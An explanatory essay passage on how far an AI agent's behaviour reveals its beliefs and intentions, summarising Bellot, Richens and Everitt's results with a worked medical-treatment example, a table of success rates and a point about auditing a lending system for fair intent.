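*Towards Responsible AI* acknowledges that mistaken beliefs pose a related problem. A car that misreads 30 on speed signs as 80 would seem to be speeding on purpose, though only in low-speed areas, even if it was trying to obey the law. The thesis replies that, for other road users, the behaviour is equivalent to intentional speeding. That may be enough to decide whether to take the car off the road, but a court deciding how much to blame the manufacturer would want to know about the misread signs.

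### How far behaviour reveals beliefs

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove that often no amount of observation would reveal what an agent believes, even if the agent maximises expected utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where we observe it.

In the example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B, whose effects depend on the patient's blood pressure. Of the original patients, 40 per cent had healthy blood pressure. Suppose we want to use the system for patients who take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure healthy. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that the system might have learned. The table shows each treatment's chance of success, calculated from their equations.

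| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models fit everything we have observed, but a system with the first would choose B for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose A.

Among the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already healthy, B always worked and A worked half the time, so this group contributes 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond with healthy blood pressure, so they could shift that figure by up to 0.6 in either direction. In the system's model, B's advantage could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. If blood pressure had been healthy in 80 per cent of the original patients, with the same pattern of results, the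 range would be 0.2 to 0.6, and we could be sure that the system would choose B.

Observing the system in several environments narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the system's past behaviour rules out nothing if it knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what. Uncertainty about the system's goal also widens the range. Suppose the system uses its own measure of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when the official one indicates that a patient is well. The lower limit on B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

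The same difficulty affects the counterfactual test, because guaranteeing an outcome creates a new environment. If an agent has rarely faced situations where the outcome would happen without its help, its past behaviour may be compatible with several intentions. Researchers can sometimes create the new environment and observe the agent, as they did with CoinRun. They can't do this for an accident that has already happened, or for an outcome too dangerous to arrange.

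This also shows that the theorem on behavioural intention makes strong assumptions. Ward and colleagues support it with Richens and Everitt's result that an agent's behaviour reveals its causal model if the agent performs well under a wide enough range of interventions. This result is compatible with the later findings because the observers in the medical example have seen the system in only one environment.

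Some of an agent's beliefs cannot be narrowed down even with complete knowledge of its behaviour in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues count a system as intending to be fair if, in its own model, belonging to a different group would not have changed the expected utility of its decision for anyone. They prove that any behaviour is consistent both with this intention and with a large difference between groups. An auditor could watch every decision a lending system makes and still not know whether it intends to be fair in this sense.
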